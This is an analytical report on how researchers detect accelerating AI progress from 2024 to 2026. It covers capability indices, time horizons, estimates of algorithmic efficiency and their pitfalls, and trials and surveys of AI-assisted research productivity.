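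The detection method reconstructed the abilities from the scores alone, fitted two joined straight lines to those of the frontier models, and searched for the date of the bend. It reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

The method detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

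This delay is much shorter than the 16 months the cumulative-sum test needed in the earlier example, mainly because the simulation assumes that each model has an independent error around a perfectly steady trend, whereas real research progresses unevenly. The simulation also assumes that labs release each model as soon as they complete it.

The method raised many false alarms even on these favourable data. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. If an observer initially puts the chance of an acceleration at 10%, an alarm from a method with a 38% false-positive rate raises it to 23% at most. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's blog post about the study, adds that real accelerations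 might be more gradual than a single bend.

On real data, the method found that the pace rose in spring 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the method's threshold of 2, so the method would have missed the largest known acceleration in the series.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined the same bend with data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 models that set a new record on release. They fitted two straight lines that met at each of 5,000 possible bend dates, then chose the date with the smallest total squared error.

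The best date was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to an acceleration of 90%. To measure the uncertainty, the analysts repeated the whole procedure on random resamples of the data:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
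| Acceleration factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared them on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on one measure in 90% of the resamples and on the other in about 80%. It is thus clearer that progress sped up than by how much. Much of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, where few models had many benchmark scores. GPT-4's index score, for example, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which equals about two years of progress at the old pace.

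The date is odd, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models only in September 2024. The fit may have placed it too early because it requires the two lines to meet. In a later comparison of eight kinds of curve, Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted new results best overall across the three metrics that had accelerated. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A fit with joined lines cannot jump to that higher level, so it has to start the steeper line early to reach it in time.

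The most recent trends support this explanation. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year for the reasoning frontier and 6 for the earlier non-reasoning one. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, months before any reasoning models existed. Part of the apparent acceleration in April 2024 was therefore probably a single jump in September 2024.

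### A steady rise since reasoning models

The frontier has risen almost linearly since then. It gained 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 a year. In the next ten months, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 12.5 points, or 14.9 a year. Estimates of the pace since 2024 range from about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the starting date and the models included.

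As of mid-August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. By then that score was two points below the trend line, but still inside the 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model.

That interval also gives a more realistic idea of the detection delay than the simulation does. If the pace of the public frontier had doubled on the day of Claude Fable 5's release, an extra 14 points a year, the expected score would have risen above the interval in mid-November, five months later. After a 50% increase in pace, this would take about 13 months if the interval keeps widening at its present rate. An individual model could score above the interval earlier or later by chance.

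New records are also infrequent. Thirteen reasoning models set one in the 21 months to June 2026, so a typical quarter adds only one or two points to the line. More frequent releases can make progress look faster if an analyst gives every release equal weight. Epoch AI checked for this in its comparison of curves by also calculating daily values between releases, and the conclusions held.

### Task length as a second yardstick

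METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

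On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon rose from 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with their index. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, which also implies a doubling time of about four months.

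The horizon data also show an acceleration in 2024, but its size depends on the analysis. METR researchers found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, which would be a 75% speed-up. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines and estimated a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That estimate predates a correction in March that lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

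By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the longest time horizons reliably. The January update had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Even Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, equivalent to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. The time horizon confirms that capability growth sped up in 2024, but cannot show whether it sped up again in 2026.

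### From index pace to software pace

Ho and colleagues assume that, for a given training method, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If better software has the same effect as more compute, the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute:

index = constant + *k* × log(efficiency gain × training compute)

Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *s* the growth rate of software efficiency, both in doublings a year. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the index rises in proportion to *c* + *s*. Now suppose the index speeds up by a factor *A* while compute keeps growing at the same rate. Software must then supply the whole increase. If its new rate is *s′*,

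*c* + *s′* = *A* × (*c* + *s*)

and therefore

*s′*/*s* = *A* + (*A* − 1) × *c*/*s*

If a lab's training compute and software efficiency each double twice a year, its effective compute doubles four times a year. If the index then starts rising twice as fast, effective compute must be doubling eight times a year. Compute still accounts for two of those doublings, which leaves six for software, so software progress is three times as fast as before.

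| Acceleration of the index | Software acceleration if *c* = ½*s* | if *c* = *s* | if *c* = 2*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 1.5x | 1.75x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 2x | 2.5x | 3x | 4x |
| 3x | 4x | 5x | 7x |

The middle column is a reasonable starting point because Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year to better algorithms, which puts *c*/*s* at about 0.85. The Indian Express reports that METR found a 1.9x speed-up on Anthropic's internal version of the index. If *c* equals *s*, that speed-up corresponds to software progress at 2.8 times the earlier pace.

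Davidson's thresholds refer to software progress, so an observer who uses an index needs lower ones. If *c* equals *s*, Davidson's alarm at 2x corresponds to an index that rises 1.5 times as fast. If the observer waited for the index to rise twice as fast, software progress would already have reached Davidson's danger threshold of 3x.

The conversion also magnifies uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the 2024 break becomes 1.6 to 5.2 for software, and this wider interval still excludes uncertainty about *c*/*s* and the formula's assumptions.

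### Where the conversion fails

The implied software speedup depends heavily on whether compute growth has also changed. When *c* initially equals *s*, a doubling of the index's pace means that software has sped up threefold if compute growth stayed the same, twofold if compute growth also doubled, and not at all if compute growth tripled. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these has happened.

The formula also assumes that *k*, the points gained from each doubling of effective compute, stays constant. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models and found values from 0.12 to 0.20. If a new method raised *k* from 0.12 to 0.20, the index would rise 1.67 times as fast even if compute and efficiency kept growing at the same rates. A scale-dependent improvement could have this effect, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for one.

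A more basic objection is that an index has no natural unit. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the equation the analyst chooses. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the S-shaped curve, and both fitted the data about equally well, so benchmark scores alone cannot determine the exact spacing. If the index stretches the upper part of the scale, steady growth in effective compute will look like acceleration.

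Reasoning models cause two further problems. The formula includes only training compute, so it counts any benefit from their longer answers as software progress. Their arrival also produced a jump, which a fitted line can misrepresent as a lasting change of pace.

Finally, the index may accelerate more than overall capability does. The metrics in which Epoch AI found acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's index, and that it said progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the acceleration factor.

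### The dispute over a further acceleration

Technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that public data show no further acceleration. He also judged that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. His main claim is supported by Epoch AI's frontier, which rose by almost the same amount per year before and after August 2025. Companies greatly increased their use of AI in research during that time. If this had already doubled the pace of capability gains across the industry by late 2025, the models of early 2026 would have been well above the old trend, but they were not.

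In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a response to METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger thezvi accepts that this was a valid reading of the released models, apart from a possible jump with Claude Mythos, but argues that including unreleased models changes the conclusion. Anthropic had published an acceleration of about 1.7x on its internal index, and the estimate rose to about 1.9x when METR included the company's newer, unreleased models. He quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford, who makes the same point about AI companies in general.

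Unreleased models can explain why the public data lag behind, but a constant lag would not hide an acceleration permanently. If a company always releases its models four months after completing them, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one and bends four months later. The public trend would stay straight for longer only if companies kept lengthening the delay or never released their best models. Naam wrote too early to see a speed-up that began in the summer of 2026. Even without a release lag, a doubling in June would not have stood out until November.

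The public data also look different for Anthropic alone. In Epoch AI's September edition, the company's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. None of the company's later models in the data beat that score, so extending the second period to mid-August lowers the ratio to 1.4.

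One company can speed up while the industry's frontier advances at the same rate as before. Anthropic's models trailed the leaders in late 2025, and part of its fast rise was catching up. One lab's record is more relevant to whether AI research speeds itself up than a frontier led by different companies at different times. But it is noisier, because it contains fewer models and depends more on when each one is released.

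A straight frontier doesn't prove that software progress is steady either. If *c* equals *s* and the growth rate of training compute falls by half, the index keeps rising at the same rate only if software progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. Naam's reading of the public data can be right about capability even if software progress has accelerated and made up for slower growth in compute.

The scores of models released after the summer will be a better test of acceleration. Epoch AI's trend puts the frontier at about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Several releases scoring above 176 would be hard to reconcile with a steady pace. Scores near 170 would be evidence against an industry-wide acceleration, unless companies had withheld their strongest models.

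## Disputes over what efficiency figures contain, 2025 to 2026

To convert a capability index into software progress, an observer needs to know how much efficiency software adds in an ordinary year. Researchers published several estimates for language models in 2025 and 2026, with central figures from about 1.6x to about 60x. The estimates differ partly because they can include gains from new algorithms, better training text, distillation from larger models and scale itself. Some of these gains can make a lab's research appear to speed up when it has not.

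### Estimates from 1.6x to 60x a year

Ho and colleagues got three answers from the data behind their 2025 capability index. Their main method gave 6x a year, a standard regression gave 20x, and direct comparison of individual models gave about 10x, according to Epoch AI's newsletter essay, which collects the published figures. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found 3x. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found 16x or 57x, depending on how he averaged his results. The 10x guess in Epoch AI's essay comes from its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2025 study.

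| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10x | 2x to 400x (full range) | 3.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) | 2.8 months |
| Scher, median | 16x | | 3 months |
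| Scher, weighted average | 57x | | 2 months |
| Scher, overall expectation | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 2.8 months |
| Anson Ho, best guess in 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 3.6 months |

Taking the baseline from one study and the current pace from another could suggest an acceleration that never happened, because studies can measure different things. The best-known estimate for 2012 to 2023, about 3x a year, covers only pretraining. Scher's median for 2023 to 2025, 16x a year, includes post-training and uses a different measure of capability. At those rates, compute requirements halve 1.6 times and 4 times a year, an apparent acceleration of 2.5x, which would be enough to trigger Davidson's alarm.

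Scher's figure is also limited to catch-up progress, or how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's output. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with them.

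Figures that agree may still measure different things. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. The post attributes most of the gain in running cost to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

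### Lines through equal scores

Scher picked a score and found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. He repeated this for a series of scores, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

The results ranged from 2.1x a year at a score of 50 to nearly 30,000x at a score of 45. The higher figure came from six models released within seven months. Scher weighted each score level by his own judgment and gave no weight to scores of 50 or more. Leaving out the result for 45 would lower his weighted average from 57x to about 25x but hardly change the median.

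A commenter suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result. Both models had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them would look very efficient. After Scher removed them and got a weighted average of 44x and a median of 16x, the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still considered the method unreliable but made a similar forecast, that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of 12.7 in a year.

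The method is least reliable over short periods. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies an annual gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The fivefold difference shows how much the two companies differed in efficiency, but it is almost no evidence of what either learned in that month.

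### Fitted statistical models

The other method, which the 2022 and 2024 studies also used, fits one equation to all the models at once. It estimates how many points models gain in a year at constant compute, and how many they gain from each doubling of compute:

yearly gain = 2^(points gained in a year / points gained per doubling)

If scores rise by 3 points a year, software progress is 8x a year if doubling compute adds 1 point, but 2.8x if it adds 2. A modest error in the value of compute therefore produces a large error in the yearly gain. This method uses more data than fitting single lines does, but it depends on the equation being right.

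Most such equations ignore differences in software quality between labs, which causes the selection bias that Whitfill identified. Ho concedes that this could be a devastating objection to his 2024 estimate. He still thinks that software efficiency improves severalfold a year, because different approaches are all consistent with that rate and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing GPT models on this test suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

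### Looking for the inventions behind the total

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the algorithmic inventions that made training an estimated 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual parts with older versions (a procedure called ablation), and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

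Most of the changes made little difference. A better optimizer improved efficiency 1.87x, as did moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44x, and a newer activation function 1.17x. Changes to the learning-rate schedule improved it by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. The separate effects of four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.43x, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T. They estimate that the changes they tested account for less than 10x and that others described in the literature contribute less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100x.

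Most of the missing progress appeared when they trained models of several sizes and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3x to 26x. In their fitted curves, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The advantage therefore grows as compute to the power of about 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4x for each tenfold increase in compute. A 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so later refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

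The other large scale-dependent improvement was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new rule reduces the compute needed by nearly 10x at the 2025 compute frontier, which they put at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the Transformer's advantage to the same scale gives a gain of 846x. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the total 21,400x gain over an LSTM, measured on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year.

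### How faster scaling can look like faster research

The same series of models can show rapid software progress or none, depending on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a lab trained the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year without any new invention. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer might not grow at all. The researchers assume, for instance, that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, has a constant 2x advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

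Such a lab can also appear to accelerate with no change in its research if its compute grows faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows 4.2x a year. If the lab's compute grew 17.6x a year instead, it would double twice as often, and the efficiency gain relative to an LSTM would rise from 1.63x to about 2.7x a year, which is twice the measured rate of software progress on a log scale.

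Slower compute growth can hide an acceleration in invention. Suppose new inventions add another 1.5x a year at every scale, so total efficiency grows by 1.63 × 1.5 = 2.4x. The lab then doubles its pace of invention, which raises the inventions' contribution to 2.25x, while its compute doubles only half as often. The scale-dependent part falls to 1.28x, and the total rises to 2.9x. Measured by how often the compute requirement halves, software progress seems only 18% faster.

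*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in a toy model. Researchers usually write capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of algorithms, and calculate *A* as *C*/*T*. In the toy model,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. Beyond that point, *C*/*T* simply equals *T*, and the supposed measure of algorithms follows compute. A lab in this position could speed up its research enormously and see nothing in its measurements until it trained a larger model.

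Measuring at a fixed amount of compute removes much of the problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' figures to measure efficiency both ways for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400x when measured as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it rose 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from a single change, from LSTMs to Transformers.

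A lab that retrains its old recipes should therefore use the same set of compute budgets in every round. If the gap between an old recipe and a new one widens with compute, the new one contains a scale-dependent improvement. The lab can then tell how much of the gain came from inventing the improvement and how much came later from using it at a larger scale. However, small fixed budgets can miss an invention that helps only in very large models.

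### Objections to the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained their Transformers with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, then extended the curves to 10²³. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might change with scale. A revised version of the study lowers the total gain by 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x. It also varies the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves are held to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or about 1.8x to 2.6x a year over eleven years.

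Better tuning of LSTMs could also narrow their gap with Transformers. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so other settings might also help LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that such settings could change the relationship with scale.

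Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated scale dependence. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2x advantage, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grew with compute. One found 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also thinks the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from its successes. No one has measured how that gain changes with compute.

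The switch to Transformers happened years ago, so it can't explain a speed-up in 2026 unless the analyst still measures against LSTMs. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. The important question for detecting acceleration is whether a lab's latest improvements depend on scale, which the lab has to test itself.

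### Better data

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data explains most measured gains, though he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested the idea on a small scale. The experiment took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a single text collection isn't a fair measure for models trained on different text.

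Better data reduced the compute needed by 12x over the six years, and better model recipes by 3.7x. The separate gains multiply to 44x, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15x, or 1.57x a year. The experimenters say this is lower than other estimates partly because their runs were too small to benefit from some improvements. They also left out synthetic data and new text written by experts.

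Better data counts as software progress, so an acceleration it causes is real. But a lab can produce that acceleration by spending more on contractors, without faster research or help from AI. The acceleration may also be temporary, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and a lab can improve its selection only so far.

The test can exaggerate or hide the gain. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse in the experiment than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A lab that broadened its data in this way could seem to slow down even as its models became more useful, or seem to speed up if it chose text that resembled the test.

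Gains measured on small models may also shrink at full scale. A large model can learn from messier text than a small one, which has less capacity. Forethought cites a study in which filtering training data helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. A lab that tracks progress only in small runs could therefore mistake better filtering for faster progress at the frontier.

Improvements in data may nonetheless be an early sign of a real acceleration from AI. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the experimenters cite, noted that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and testing the results.

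### Distillation and synthetic data

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives an efficiency gain of about 33x. But the student could not have been trained without the teacher. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the two together took 103, so distillation saved nothing. If BERT's compute were divided among ten such students, each would account for 13 units, a gain of about 7.7x.

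A lab that starts distilling its models can therefore show a large false acceleration. If its ordinary progress is 3x a year and distillation adds 33x that year, the measured gain is 99x, which is more than four times the usual number of halvings. Once the lab distils every model in the same way, the extra gain disappears from the yearly rate. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward its first student creates the opposite error, because the lab then seems to slow down whenever it trains a new teacher. The same problem arises with synthetic data when a larger model writes the training text.

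Distillation affects estimates for frontier models less, because it mainly reproduces existing abilities with less compute. Even so, Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. He doubts that distillation explains all the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. A lab can check the effect on its own figures by reporting compute both with and without the teacher model's share.

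### Training towards benchmarks

Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles popular tests, and test questions leak into public text over time. The commenter on Scher's post gave both as reasons to think his estimate is too high. Ho makes only a small allowance for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

If developers tune harder for benchmarks than they used to, scores will show an acceleration that doesn't appear in real work. Scores can also hide progress. If a lab removes leaked benchmark questions from its training text, its scores may fall or stay flat even as its models improve. Running old and new models on private tasks reduces both errors.

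### Which errors cancel within one lab

A lab that studies its own history knows how much compute it used, and differences between companies don't affect the result. Whether the remaining errors cancel depends on how they change over time. Suppose a lab's compute requirements halved 1.5 times a year in the baseline period and now halve 3 times a year, a true acceleration of 2x:

| Error | Measured baseline, halvings a year | Measured current pace | Measured acceleration |
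|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3 | 2x |
| Every FLOP count is 20% too high | 1.5 | 3 | 2x |
| A wrong value for compute doubles every rate | 3 | 6 | 2x |
| Benchmark tuning adds 0.5 halvings in every year | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75x |
| Distillation adds 1.5 halvings in the current year only | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3x |
| Scaling added 1 halving a year in the baseline but adds none now | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2x |

An error that inflates every reading or every rate in the same proportion cancels when two periods are compared. Steady benchmark tuning cancels only partly, because it adds the same amount to a slow year as to a fast one, which makes the acceleration look smaller. Changes in practice between the two periods distort the comparison most.

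Whitfill's selection bias also affects comparisons that outsiders make between two periods of public data. The formula for the bias includes the growth rate of datasets as well as the rate of progress, so the error isn't a constant multiple of the true rate and doesn't cancel out. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how labs behave. Putting a true rate of 90% into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives about 52% and 153%. A true doubling would look like a 3.2-fold acceleration in the first case and a 1.65-fold one in the second.

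A lab avoids this bias if it retrains its old and new recipes at compute budgets set in advance, because a recipe's quality then doesn't affect how much compute it gets. The lab still needs to record the dates when it began distilling, changed its spending on data or changed its rate of scaling, so that it can check whether an apparent acceleration began at the same time as one of those changes.

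## Finding out whether AI is the cause, 2025 to 2026

Researchers couldn't tell from a faster trend alone whether AI had contributed to it. In 2025 and 2026 they also used controlled trials, staff surveys, counts of finished code and records of who did the work.

### Other reasons for a speed-up

A lab's staff and computing power usually grow whether or not AI helps with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by METR economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, cites estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. This growth doesn't necessarily cause acceleration, because improvements become harder to find and a lab needs ever more research effort just to keep its pace. By the paper's rough figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year.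 If effort grew ninefold a year instead, the same relationship implies that compute requirements would eventually halve twice as often, without any help from AI. Attributing an acceleration to AI therefore requires checking whether staff and compute are growing faster than they did in the baseline period.

Better data and lucky discoveries can also speed up software progress, and a lab's dated records should show when each arrived. Even if progress sped up around the time one of them arrived, AI could still be a cause, because it may have filtered the data or run the experiments that led to the discovery.

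Several causes can act at once. METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives an example, using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, imagines a lab whose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.52 times as productive. AI contributes a factor of 2 and compute a factor of 2.55, for a total of 5.1. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 43% of the speed-up. (METR later put AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up at about 80%.)

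The trend in progress can be a misleading sign of whether AI research is amplifying itself. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur without it.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial rules out these rival causes because the same people work both with and without AI, on randomly assigned tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial METR ran with 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

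The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Because the programmers defined their tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

The result applies to a narrow setting. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had strict quality standards, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may help in other settings and that later tools may help in this one.

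METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
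| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably increased their number. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took.

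A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven of ten tasks and 70% on the other three, and all ten take equally long by hand. If a programmer withholds those three, the measured saving is 10%, although the true average is 28%. METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit for these programmers. The bias also grows as the tools improve, because people become less willing to work without them. A series of such trials could therefore show a steady effect while the true effect was rising.

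METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials with fixed tasks. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A lab could run such a trial for each new model by randomly giving some staff that model and others the previous one. Staff might accept this more readily than working without AI.

Evidence from records of AI use takes less work to gather. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These estimates cover only tasks people chose to give the agent, including some that nobody would have done by hand, so they overstate the gain in a whole week's work.

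### Surveys

Surveys are easy to run inside a lab, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how much more useful work people produced. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project barely needed a dashboard.

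METR's respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x. Their median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which of three questions METR used. On one question, they estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

The growth from 1.3x to 2x matters more than either level for measuring a change of pace. It implies that AI multiplied people's productivity by about 1.5 times as much in March 2026 as a year earlier. If respondents overstate the benefit by the same proportion each year, the error cancels. However, they gave both answers at the same time and may have misremembered 2025. METR's first trial, which covered March 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down.

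METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Anthropic polled its own researchers in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent, out of 130, estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. It expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought through the question or their own biases.

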